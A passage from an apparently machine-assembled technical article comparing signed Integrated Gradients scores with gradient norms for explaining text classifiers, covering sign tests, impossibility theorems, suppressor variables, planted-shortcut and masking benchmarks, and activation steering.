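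Integrated Gradients is linear, so subtracting the scores for two logits, calculated with the same baseline, gives the same result as applying the method to the difference between the logits. The last two columns of the table show an example. The resulting scores are complete for that difference. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains the same kind of difference, but scores concepts extracted from a network instead of input tokens. A positive score there means that the concept favours the target class over the alternative, called the foil.

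Nelson applied Integrated Gradients to a Transformer that classifies gut bacteria samples as coming from a healthy person or someone with inflammatory bowel disease. He computed the scores for the "disease" logit minus the "healthy" logit, so a positive score supported "disease". He then compared them with attention weights, which are never negative. Of the fifteen species with the highest attention, four were also among the fifteen that most strongly supported "healthy", and only one was among the fifteen that most strongly supported "disease". Treating high attention as a sign of disease would therefore have been wrong for at least four of the fifteen.

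Rescaling the scores before subtracting them can reverse signs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh divide each class's Integrated Gradients scores by the norm of its score vector and then subtract. In the headline example, this preserves the signs for "sports" against "business", although the scores add up to 0.48 instead of 1.5. For "sports" against "world", the scores change from +1.5, +0.3 and +1.0 to about +0.10, −0.08 and −0.09. "Sells" and "striker" then appear to favour "world" only because the "world" scores were small before the rescaling.

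Explaining a probability compares the class with all its rivals at once. Its gradient is

∇p_a = p_a × Σ_b p_b (∇z_a − ∇z_b)

where the sum runs over the other classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), which examined explanations of image classifiers, describes this as a weighted contrast. The likeliest rivals have the most weight. In the headline example, "business" is at least as likely as "world" at every point on the path, so the −1.5 for "sells" outweighs the +0.3 and its probability score is negative. The weights change along the path, however, so for a question about two particular classes, the difference between their logits is easier to interpret.

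### An interaction: "not good"

In a linear model, each word has the same effect whatever the other words are. Negation is the simplest case in which this fails. Let g and n be 1 if "good" and "not" are present and 0 if they are absent, and let the score for "positive" be

f = g − 2ng

The text "good" has an output of 1, "not" by itself has an output of 0, and "not good" has an output of −1. With a baseline of 0 for both words, g and n both equal α at each point on the path to "not good". The derivatives there are

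∂f/∂g = 1 − 2n = 1 − 2α

∂f/∂n = −2g = −2α

Averaged over the path, these are 0 and −1. Both displacements are 1, so the averages are also the scores.

| Method | good | not | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Gradient size at the text | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in output from 0 to −1. But "good" scores zero, even though removing it would change the output from −1 to 0. In the first half of the path, "not" is less than half present and "good" raises the output by 0.25. In the second half, "not" reverses this effect, so "good" lowers the output by 0.25 and cancels the earlier increase.

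This also follows from linearity. The term g contributes +1, all of which goes to "good". The term −2ng contributes −2, which Integrated Gradients splits equally between the two words. "Good" therefore gets 1 − 1 = 0 and "not" gets −1. The Shapley values are the same. Adding "good" before "not" raises the output by 1 and adding it afterwards lowers the output by 1, so its average contribution is 0. Leave-one-out assigns the full −2 to each word, so its scores add up to −3.

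With a slightly weaker negation, the methods disagree about the sign. For f = g − 1.5ng, Integrated Gradients gives "good" a score of +0.25, while leave-one-out gives −0.5. Both scores are correct, because "good" raised the output more than it lowered it along the path from the baseline, but deleting it from the full text would raise the output. A user who wants to know which words to delete to make the text more positive needs leave-one-out.

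A zero score therefore does not prove that the classifier ignored a token, although the dummy axiom guarantees that any ignored token scores zero. Positive and negative contributions can cancel along the path or between the entries of an embedding, and a token also scores zero if the baseline already contains it. Nelson kept each bacterial species' identity in the baseline and varied only its abundance, so species identity always scored exactly zero, although the model used it in every calculation.

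Nelson proposes splitting the path into segments and scoring each one separately, which reveals cancellation of the kind in "not good". With two equal segments, "good" would score +0.25 and −0.25. The gradient norm also shows that the output is sensitive to "good" in this example.

### Testing the sign

The usual deletion tests check whether high-scoring tokens matter, but not whether their signs are right. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, proposed a test of the sign:

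1. Find the token with the largest absolute score for the predicted class.
2. Remove it and run the model again.
3. Count a violation if the class's probability moves in the opposite direction to the one that the sign implies. After the removal of a token with a positive score, for example, the probability should fall.

They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token, which were cutting it out, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a mask token. The experiments covered nine datasets, including film and restaurant reviews, news articles, and questions about images. Integrated Gradients failed in 4% of cases for BUTD, a network that answers questions about images, and in 23% for a convolutional network with an attention layer. Liu and colleagues single out these two settings to show how much the failure rate varies between models. The averages vary even more:

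| Scores | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention weights times their gradients | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |

The sign of the largest Integrated Gradients score was usually right for the simpler models, but barely more reliable than that of a random score for the Transformers. Both Transformers answered questions about images, so the result may not carry over to text classifiers such as BERT, but it is a good reason to check the signs before relying on them. Liu and colleagues suspected that depth was responsible. When they added layers to the simpler models, violations increased for almost every method on two sets of reviews. Layer normalisation may also contribute, since it disturbs both gradient times input and Integrated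 Gradients from a zero baseline.

An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of a method to see what each part contributed, shows how much the gradient's sign matters. On Yelp reviews, the four versions had these violation rates:

| Version | Violations on Yelp |
|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 0.31 |
| Attention weights times gradient | 0.02 |
| Attention weights times the absolute value of the gradient | 0.15 |
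| Attention weights times the sign of the gradient | 0.16 |

The gradients here are taken with respect to the attention weights, not the token embeddings. The gradient's sign and its absolute value each halved the violation rate when used alone. The absolute value cannot mark any token as negative, so it must have helped by changing which token scored highest, making that token more likely to support the predicted class. The full gradient did far better than either part.

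Liu and colleagues did not test gradient norms, and their test would not suit norms because they are never negative. If we treated each norm as a positive score, the test would measure only how often the most sensitive token opposes the predicted class.

The test has limits for signed scores too, because it examines only one token per text and the shortened text may be unlike the training data. It also compares Integrated Gradients with leave-one-out, which measures something different. Suppose two words a and b, each either 0 or 1, give the output f = a + 0.75b − 1.5ab. Alone, a raises the output by 1 and b raises it by 0.75, but together they raise it by only 0.25. Integrated Gradients gives a score of +0.25 to a and 0 to b. Removing a raises the output from 0.25 to 0.75, so the test counts a violation, even though the score is correct by the definition of Integrated Gradients. A violation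 therefore shows that the sign can't be relied on to predict the effect of a deletion, but it doesn't prove that the calculation went wrong.

The standard deletion tests would not have revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues compared groups of examples with violation rates from 0 to 100% and found that all the groups scored nearly the same on these tests. The tests remove many tokens at once, so the correct signs of other tokens can hide a wrong sign on the token with the largest score.

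### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, question whether scores like these can reveal how a model behaves near the input. They consider a user who wants to choose between two hypotheses about one feature, such as that raising it slightly would raise the output, or that it would lower it. The user sees only the attribution. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value. ("Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.)

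According to the theorem, no rule for turning the attribution into a decision can beat random guessing in the worst case if the class of models is rich enough. If the rule correctly accepts one hypothesis with probability s, then for some model in the class it correctly accepts the other with probability at most 1 − s. A coin flip already achieves this bound, with a probability of 50% for each hypothesis.

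The reason is easiest to see with a single input. Completeness fixes its score at f(x) − f(x′), whatever the slope of f at x. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, and compare two functions:

- One rises steadily from 0 to 1, so its slope at 2 is +0.5.
- The other rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1 and then falls to 1 at x = 2, where its slope is −1.

Both inputs have a score of +1, but a small increase raises the output of one function and lowers that of the other. The general proof also keeps the desired behaviour near the input and changes the function farther away to give the score any chosen value. It requires only that the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of models can represent such changes, as ordinary neural networks can.

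A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero score does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. The problem also arises in models that were not contrived to produce it. Bilodeau and colleagues study the family f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution. When the baselines average zero but mostly lie far from it, the score and the slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of the models.

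The plain gradient can always detect whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output, so a gradient norm is more reliable than an Integrated Gradients score for that purpose. Experiments on five tabular datasets agreed with the theory. At choosing whether to raise or lower a feature and at detecting sensitivity, Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case, while gradients and LIME were sometimes much better. On three image datasets, all the methods were close to random guessing.

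One reply is that Integrated Gradients was not designed to answer the question the theorem addresses. In the example, the score of +1 correctly gives the rise from the baseline for both functions, and the mistake is to treat it as a slope. This reply defends the exact reading of the score but rules out a common use, because people often use scores to predict what a change would do.

Another reply is that the theorem is about the worst case, and trained models may be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues accept this possibility and ran their experiments because of it, but none of the experiments involved text. Users of text classifiers also usually want to know what would happen if they deleted or replaced a word, rather than if they moved its embedding slightly, and replacing a word with the baseline falls outside the neighbourhood that the theorem covers. But the example of "not good"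 shows that Integrated Gradients can give the wrong answer about deletions as well.

At least one objection of this type also applies to gradient norms. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. The paper proves that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because such a function can have any gradient at one point and still give the same outputs on any finite sample of other points. The result also applies to anything calculated from the gradient, including its norm, and holds for any finite number of explanations. Gradients become informative if the user knows that they cannot change too quickly between nearby inputs.

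Günther and colleagues study tabular data and leave text for later research. For exploring data or finding bugs, an occasional misleading explanation may do little harm, but they see a serious problem where people rely on explanations in legal or safety-critical decisions.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and answering it by running the model many times. In one of their examples, with ten continuous features, a reliable answer takes roughly 20,000 runs. A question about one word in a text can take far fewer. To find out whether "sells" helped the model choose "sports" over "business", a user can replace the word with a few plausible alternatives and compare the two logits each time. The signed scores remain useful for choosing which words to test.

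### Words that do not predict the class

A classifier can give weight to a feature that has no relationship with the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with two features:

x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

In this example, x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where z is the true class, either +1 or −1, and η is random noise. The class can't be predicted from x₂ alone, because x₂ contains only noise. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so a linear model with weights 1 and −1 subtracts the noise from x₁ and predicts the class perfectly. A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor variable.

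With a baseline of zeros, the Integrated Gradients score of x₂ is −η. If z = 1 and η = 0.5, the scores are +1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. If η = −0.5, both scores are +0.5. The suppressor appears to oppose the class in the first case and support it in the second, although it has no association with the class. The gradient has a size of 1 for both features, so gradient norms also highlight the suppressor. In other versions of the problem, the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the highest scores does not remove it.

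Exclamation marks could act as a suppressor in film reviews. Suppose some reviewers write enthusiastically about everything, so the number of words such as "amazing" reflects both their opinion of the film and their general style, while exclamation marks reflect only their style. A good classifier would then subtract something for exclamation marks, so they would have negative scores for "positive" even if they were equally common in positive and negative reviews.

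Wilming and colleagues argue that people told that a feature is important usually assume it is related to the class. By that standard, a non-zero score for a suppressor is wrong. Methods that use statistics from the training data can avoid this error. One calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is zero for x₂ because noise is unrelated to the class. Deletion tests do not reveal the error, because removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse.

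The best reply is that the score is meant to explain the model, and the model uses x₂, which a score of zero would hide. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes features that influence a model's decision from features that are statistically related to the class. A suppressor belongs only to the first group. Integrated Gradients and gradient norms describe influence on the model's decision, so the objection does not show that they are unfaithful.

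Suppressors limit what users can learn about the world from the scores. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that suppressors may not match what an expert expects, and that changing one may have no effect on the real outcome. For example, removing the exclamation marks from a review would raise the classifier's score for "positive" without changing the reviewer's opinion of the film. The analysis by Wilming and colleagues covers only a linear problem with two features, and they expect real suppressors to have some association with the class. To check whether a high-scoring word is typical of a class, a developer can count how often it occurs in each class of the training data.

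## Experiments comparing Integrated Gradients with gradient norms

Two experiments on text classifiers led to opposite conclusions about which scores are more faithful. In the first, gradient norms identified the decisive tokens in BERT almost perfectly, while Integrated Gradients often missed them. In the second, on the closely related RoBERTa, signed Integrated Gradients scored far higher than gradient norms. The results are compatible because the experiments measured different abilities and ran Integrated Gradients differently.

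### Planting a known shortcut

Tests of faithfulness usually have no correct answer to compare an explanation with. Bastings and colleagues created one by planting a rule in the training data. They wanted to know which scores would help a developer find shortcuts, which are rules that a model learns from its training data but that fail elsewhere. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews rely mostly on ratings such as "3 out of 10" rather than the rest of the review.

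The procedure had five steps:

1. Add new tokens to the vocabulary that never occur in the original texts.
2. Copy randomly chosen texts, insert the new tokens at random positions, and set each label according to the planted rule. These copies made each dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both classifiers on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
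5. Score the tokens in these texts and check whether the shortcut tokens come out on top.

There were three kinds of rule:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | One token means class 0 and another means class 1 |
| Token in context | The same tokens decide the class, but only if a further special token is also present |
| Ordered pair | Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the class |

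For the last two rules, the researchers also put one of the special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the classifier could not identify when the rule applied from one special token alone.

They planted each rule in three datasets: SST-2, whose sentences average about 20 tokens; IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. The classifiers trained on the enlarged data labelled at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, while those trained on the original data got 50%, no better than chance. So the first group had learned the rule, and nothing else in the shortcut texts predicted the label. Other words could still have had a small influence on the logit, but the results were very similar when the planted rule contradicted the text's original label.

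Bastings and colleagues used two measures. Precision is the share of the shortcut tokens that appear in the top one or two places, according to whether the rule involves one or two tokens. Mean rank is how far down the list a user must read to find them all, so the best possible value is 1 or 2. They ranked tokens by their signed scores for the predicted class, from most positive to most negative, which puts a shortcut token with a large negative score at the bottom.

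### Results for BERT and LSTMs

The table gives the precision for BERT. Each cell lists the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order.

| Scores for BERT | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1 or L2) | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient, logit | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
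| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, zeros, logit | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding, logit | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.46 / 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask token, logit | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
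| Integrated Gradients, mask token, probability | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |

The gradient norm had a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 and the best possible mean rank in all nine settings. Integrated Gradients did best overall with a logit as the output and the mask token as the baseline, where its precision ranged from 0.47 to 0.99. With a probability as the output and padding as the baseline, its precision fell as low as 0.10. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 helped only with the token in context, and only when the output was a probability. LIME also produces signed scores, and it did at least as well as the best overall version of Integrated Gradients in every setting, so methods with signed scores don't necessarily fail the test.

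The mean of the gradient, whose sign is unrelated to the token's contribution, had a low precision of 0.34 to 0.46 for BERT. Bastings and colleagues use this result to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only 12 to 13% of single-token shortcuts in SST-2 when they used the mean of the gradient and a mean-based version of Integrated Gradients.

For LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, the order was mostly reversed:

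| Scores for LSTMs | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, zeros, logit | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.99 / 0.67 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word token, logit | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.78 |

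With rules that involve two tokens, the gradient norm had a precision of about 0.5, as it would if it found one token and missed the other. Integrated Gradients was more likely to put both tokens at the top, but when it missed one, that token could be very far down the ranking, so precision alone makes the method look better than it was. For the token-in-context rule on IMDB, a user would have to read 118 places down the Integrated Gradients ranking to find both tokens, but only 22 places down the gradient norm ranking.

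Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradient norms work better for BERT because its residual connections, which carry a copy of each vector around a layer, make the gradients less noisy. They did not test this explanation. All of their results come from a single run with one trained copy of each model, and every task was to sort English texts into two classes.

### Signs and the zero baseline in BERT

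The mean ranks suggest that some of the BERT failures were errors of sign. On SST-2, gradient times input ranked the single shortcut token first in 29% of the texts, yet the token's mean rank was 17. Its average rank in the other 71% must have been about 24. The sentences have only about 20 tokens, or slightly more after BERT splits rare words, so the token must usually have been at or near the bottom.

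The same calculation gives similar results for the other two datasets. Ordering the tokens randomly gave mean ranks of 11, 120 and 27 on the three datasets, from which we can estimate the average text lengths.

| Dataset | Shortcut token in first place | Average rank otherwise | Approximate length of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 29% | 24 | 21 |
| IMDB | 59% | 257 | 239 |
| Toxicity | 41% | 55 | 53 |

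The most negative score is at the bottom of the list, so gradient times input seems to have given the shortcut token a large score in most texts, but often with the wrong sign. Sorting by absolute value might have found many more of the tokens, but Bastings and colleagues do not report that comparison. Integrated Gradients, with the mask token as the baseline and a logit as the output, largely avoided the problem on SST-2, where the mean rank of the single token was 2.

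Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT settings, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. Layer normalisation can cause this match, because it makes each step from a zero baseline only rescale the gradient-times-input scores. On the LSTMs, which have no such layer, the two methods gave different results. The BERT result is therefore evidence against using a zero baseline, but it gives little evidence on whether averaging gradients along a path is useful.

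### Masking tokens in order of importance

The second experiment used real texts with no planted rule. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues masked the tokens with the highest scores and measured how much worse the model performed. Heavily masked texts are usually unlike the training data, and an earlier remedy was to retrain the model on them. However, retraining takes a lot of computation and tests a different model from the one that needs explaining.

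Madsen and colleagues instead trained RoBERTa to handle masked text from the start. They left half the texts in each training batch unchanged and masked random tokens in the rest, drawing a masking rate between 0 and 100% for each text. On average over 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on unmasked text. When they masked every token, the model did about as well as always guessing the most common class, whereas a model with ordinary training did worse. They also compared the models' internal vectors for masked texts with those for validation texts, and found that the masked texts consistently resembled the validation texts only in the model with the new training.

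The faithfulness test then went as follows:

1. Score all the tokens and mask the top 10%.
2. Score the partly masked text again and mask another 10%.
3. Continue until every token is masked, recording the model's performance at each stage.
4. Compare the resulting curve with the curve for masking tokens at random.

The second step matters because texts are often redundant. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", masking one can make the other more important.

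The score is the area between the two curves, divided by the area for an ideal method that brings performance down to the fully masked level immediately:

relative score = 100 × (area between random curve and method's curve) / (area between random curve and fully masked level)

Suppose that random masking gives accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% with none, half and all of the tokens masked. Calculated from these three points, a method that lowers the middle value to 55% has a relative score of 37.5, and one that lowers it to 20% has a score of 125. The score can exceed 100 only if accuracy falls below its level with all tokens masked.

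These are the relative scores for RoBERTa-base, averaged over five training runs. The second dataset, bAbI-2, contains short artificial stories with questions about them.

| Scores | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient norm (L1) | 40.3 | 96.3 |
| Gradient times input, absolute | 23.5 | 92.0 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12.2 | 65.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 98.3 |
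| Integrated Gradients, signed | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search | 187.3 | 139.2 |

Beam search tries many orders of masking and keeps those that lower performance most, so it optimises the test directly.

Signed Integrated Gradients scored more than twice as high as the gradient norm on SST-2, but taking absolute values removed nearly all of this advantage. Absolute Integrated Gradients scored 45.3 and the gradient norm scored 40.4, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The intervals also overlap on bAbI-2. On some other datasets, the gradient norm did as well as absolute Integrated Gradients or better. It scored 62.2 against 62.3 on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and 36.8 against 25.4 on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences have the same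 meaning. Signed Integrated Gradients scored 113.5 on SNLI and 59.9 on MRPC. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the sign is useful, but hardly any evidence that averaging along the path improves the sizes of the scores.

Signed gradient times input did worse than random masking on SST-2, but its absolute value did better. The magnitudes were therefore informative and the signs misleading, which is consistent with the mean ranks for BERT. Transformers also caused many sign errors in the violation test described earlier.

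Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zeros here too, with 20 steps, but its results differed greatly from those of gradient times input. This is likely because Madsen and colleagues applied the methods to a vector with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the actual word and 0 for all others. Moving this vector towards zero shrinks the word embedding but not RoBERTa's position vectors, so LayerNorm does not make the steps redundant.

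This representation changes the gradient norm as well. The derivative for each vocabulary entry is the dot product of that word's embedding with the ordinary gradient g, so the L2 norm is

√(Σ_w (e_w · g)²)

where the sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary. It gives more weight to directions in which many words have large values, while the norm of g treats all directions equally. Readers should not assume that the two norms always rank tokens in the same order.

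Leave-one-out did better than Integrated Gradients on SST-2 and about equally well on bAbI-2. It had an advantage because it measures the effect of masking a token, and the model had learned to handle masks. But it was slow on long texts. For RoBERTa-base on IMDB, calculating the scores took about half an hour with gradient norms, 7 hours with Integrated Gradients and 25 hours with leave-one-out.

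### Why the two tests disagree

The planted-shortcut test involves finding one or two decisive tokens. A gradient norm can identify them even though it doesn't show which class a token supports. Signed scores are riskier in this test because the sign helps little, and one wrong sign can move the decisive token from the top of the list to the bottom.

The masking test is different, because ordinary reviews contain words on both sides. Take the three-word example again, with "positive" as the correct class and scores of +3.0 for "great", +0.1 for "plot" and −2.5 for "dull". Replacing words with zeros in order of their scores has these effects on the logit:

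| Words replaced | Signed order | Logit | Absolute order | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | +0.6 | | +0.6 |
| 1 | great | −2.4 | great | −2.4 |
| 2 | plot | −2.5 | dull | +0.1 |
| 3 | dull | 0 | plot | 0 |

The signed order leaves "dull" until last, so the classifier gives the wrong answer after both the first and second replacements. The absolute order replaces "dull" second, and the classifier returns to the right answer. Both orders correctly rank "great" as the most important word. The signed order causes more errors only because it keeps the opposing evidence in the text.

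Madsen and colleagues note that signed methods can push the model to the opposite label, so performance may fall below the level that the relative score treats as the lowest possible. They also report the areas without the division, which on SST-2 are 12.2 for the L2 gradient norm, 13.7 for absolute Integrated Gradients and 31.8 for signed Integrated Gradients. These areas avoid the problem with the denominator, but signed methods can still gain from pushing the model to the other label. Madsen and colleagues say that comparing signed with absolute scores may not be fair and leave the decision to the reader.

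Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the user wants to know. If the user is looking for words that support the predicted class, a method that can separate supporting from opposing words deserves a higher score. A user who wants all the words that strongly affect the output, in either direction, should compare the gradient norm with the absolute Integrated Gradients scores, and the difference between those was small.

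The planted-shortcut test may be unfair in the opposite way. Under the ordered-pair rule, the second token would indicate the other class if it came first. A signed method could reasonably give it a negative score, but the test counts this as a miss. Sun concludes more generally that no single evaluation metric is enough for every task and application, and these two experiments are an example.

An older form of the masking test, which retrains the model at every stage, also gave mixed results for unsigned scores. Absolute Integrated Gradients did better on SST-2, scoring 32.9 against 26.1 for the L2 gradient norm, but the gradient norm did better on bAbI-2, scoring 57.8 against 42.0. These results are less reliable than the newer ones because retraining leaks information about the correct label.

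### Rewriting the important words

BERT and RoBERTa-base are old and small by current standards, with roughly 110 and 125 million parameters. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested attribution methods on Gemma-2b, an autoregressive model with about two billion parameters. They used one version fine-tuned for each classification task and one that follows general instructions.

Autoregressive models do not normally receive mask tokens as input, so the test replaces the important words with new ones. A second language model, the editor, is trained to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, and the editor replaces them to suit the runner-up class. If Gemma's prediction does not change, the test masks another 10%, up to 50%. A more faithful method should need fewer replacements to change the prediction.

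The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked for the fine-tuned model across 200 texts per dataset. The ranges cover three editors, and lower percentages are better. Texts whose prediction never changed count as 50%. AG News contains news articles in four classes.

| Scores | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 32.2–34.8 | 29.1–32.4 | 42.9–45.1 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 32.6–35.6 | 30.5–32.4 | 42.6–44.4 |
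| Leave-one-out | 33.4–36.6 | 32.7–34.4 | 42.0–43.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5–41.8 | 36.1–36.5 | 42.2–44.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.7–45.8 | 42.5–44.3 | 43.8–46.7 |
| Random | 44.3–46.0 | 42.7–43.8 | 44.0–46.0 |

Gradient norms performed best on both sets of reviews, where Integrated Gradients was no better than chance. On AG News, all the methods were close to chance. Leave-one-out came close to gradient norms on the reviews even though its scores are signed, so these results do not show that signed scores are a disadvantage in this test.

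However, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested Integrated Gradients under poor conditions. They used a baseline of zeros and only five steps, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300. They also rescaled the scores for each class before subtracting them, which can reverse signs. They rescaled the scores from KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values from random changes to the text, in the same way, and it also did no better than chance on the fine-tuned model. The rescaling may partly explain these poor results, but the experiment did not test its effect separately. The results are good evidence that gradient norms can work on a fine-tuned autoregressive classifier, but they provide little evidence about how well a careful version of Integrated Gradients could perform.

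For the version of Gemma that follows general instructions, the differences were much smaller. On SST-2, the L1 gradient norm needed 40.3 to 42.0% of the tokens, compared with 44.0 to 45.4% for Integrated Gradients and 44.3 to 44.8% for a random choice. On IMDB, gradient times input was best, needing 41.2 to 42.2% of the tokens. On AG News, no method consistently beat a random choice.

The editor was especially useful for the instruction-following model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh called a text unusual if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. On SST-2, masking the tokens with the highest L1 gradient norms made 94.8% of the texts unusual for this model, compared with 1.4 to 8.3% when editors replaced the tokens. For the fine-tuned model, few altered texts were unusual with either method. However, an editor may change the prediction by exploiting some other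 shortcut in the model, which would make the chosen tokens seem more influential than they are.

### Scores used to steer a model

*GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses signed scores to change a language model's behaviour. Its method starts with pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one not, such as a true answer and a common myth. It applies Integrated Gradients to the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, so a positive score means the token favoured the preferred answer.

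The method then replaces the three most positive tokens with the baseline and records how the model's internal vectors change. It does the same for the three most negative tokens. From 50 examples, it extracts the main direction of change for each group and subtracts the negative group's direction from the positive group's. Adding the resulting vector to the model's internal state while the model answers new questions steers it towards the preferred kind of answer.

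Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the tokens, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Choice of tokens | Average | TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | Toxigen (toxicity) | FaithEval (use of the given context) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 59.75 | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 |
| SmoothGrad | 58.17 | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 |
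| Plain gradient | 55.36 | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 |
| Random | 52.81 | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 |
| No steering | 50.08 | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with added random noise. Integrated Gradients had the highest average, 4.4 points above the plain gradient and 6.9 above choosing tokens at random. Random tokens still raised the average by 2.7 points, so part of the gain does not depend on which tokens are chosen.

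This is not a direct comparison with a gradient norm, because the paper defines the plain gradient as a vector and does not specify how to reduce it to one number per token. A norm also could not separate tokens into the positive and negative groups that the method requires. Accuracy after steering measures how useful the chosen tokens are for changing the model, not how faithfully the scores explain one prediction.

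Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, on TruthfulQA, is more relevant to the signs. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores substantially increased the preference for the better answer, and removing the most positive tokens reduced it. Both effects appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, so the signs were informative for groups of tokens in these newer models. The result is an average, so individual tokens may still have the wrong sign.

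### A signed ablation on images

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* contains a more controlled comparison, though only for image classifiers. At each step along the path, its method divides the change in output among the pixels, giving more weight to those with larger squared gradients. A second version differs only in multiplying each weight by the sign of the pixel's gradient at that step.

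Adding the sign improved the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the object in all six networks, from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But it made the scores less stable under small changes to the image and worse on tests of faithfulness. In one network, ViT-Base, the insertion score, which measures how quickly confidence rises as the highest-scoring pixels appear, fell from 0.69 to 0.41.

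The two comparisons removed different signs, which may explain why signs helped in the masking experiment on RoBERTa but not here. Taking the absolute value of an Integrated Gradients score discards the direction of the token's total effect. The unsigned version of the image method discards the gradient's sign at each step but keeps the sign of each change in output, so its final scores can still be negative.

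## Reading the distribution of scores over tokens and texts

An attribution profile is the list of signed scores for each token in a text, in order. The distribution of these scores has a positive tail for tokens that raised the output and a negative tail for tokens that lowered it, often with many scores near zero in between. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not their spread, so two profiles with the same sum can describe very different predictions.

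### Net sum and absolute mass

Two totals summarise a profile with scores a₁, …, aₙ:

net sum = Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

absolute mass = Σᵢ |aᵢ|

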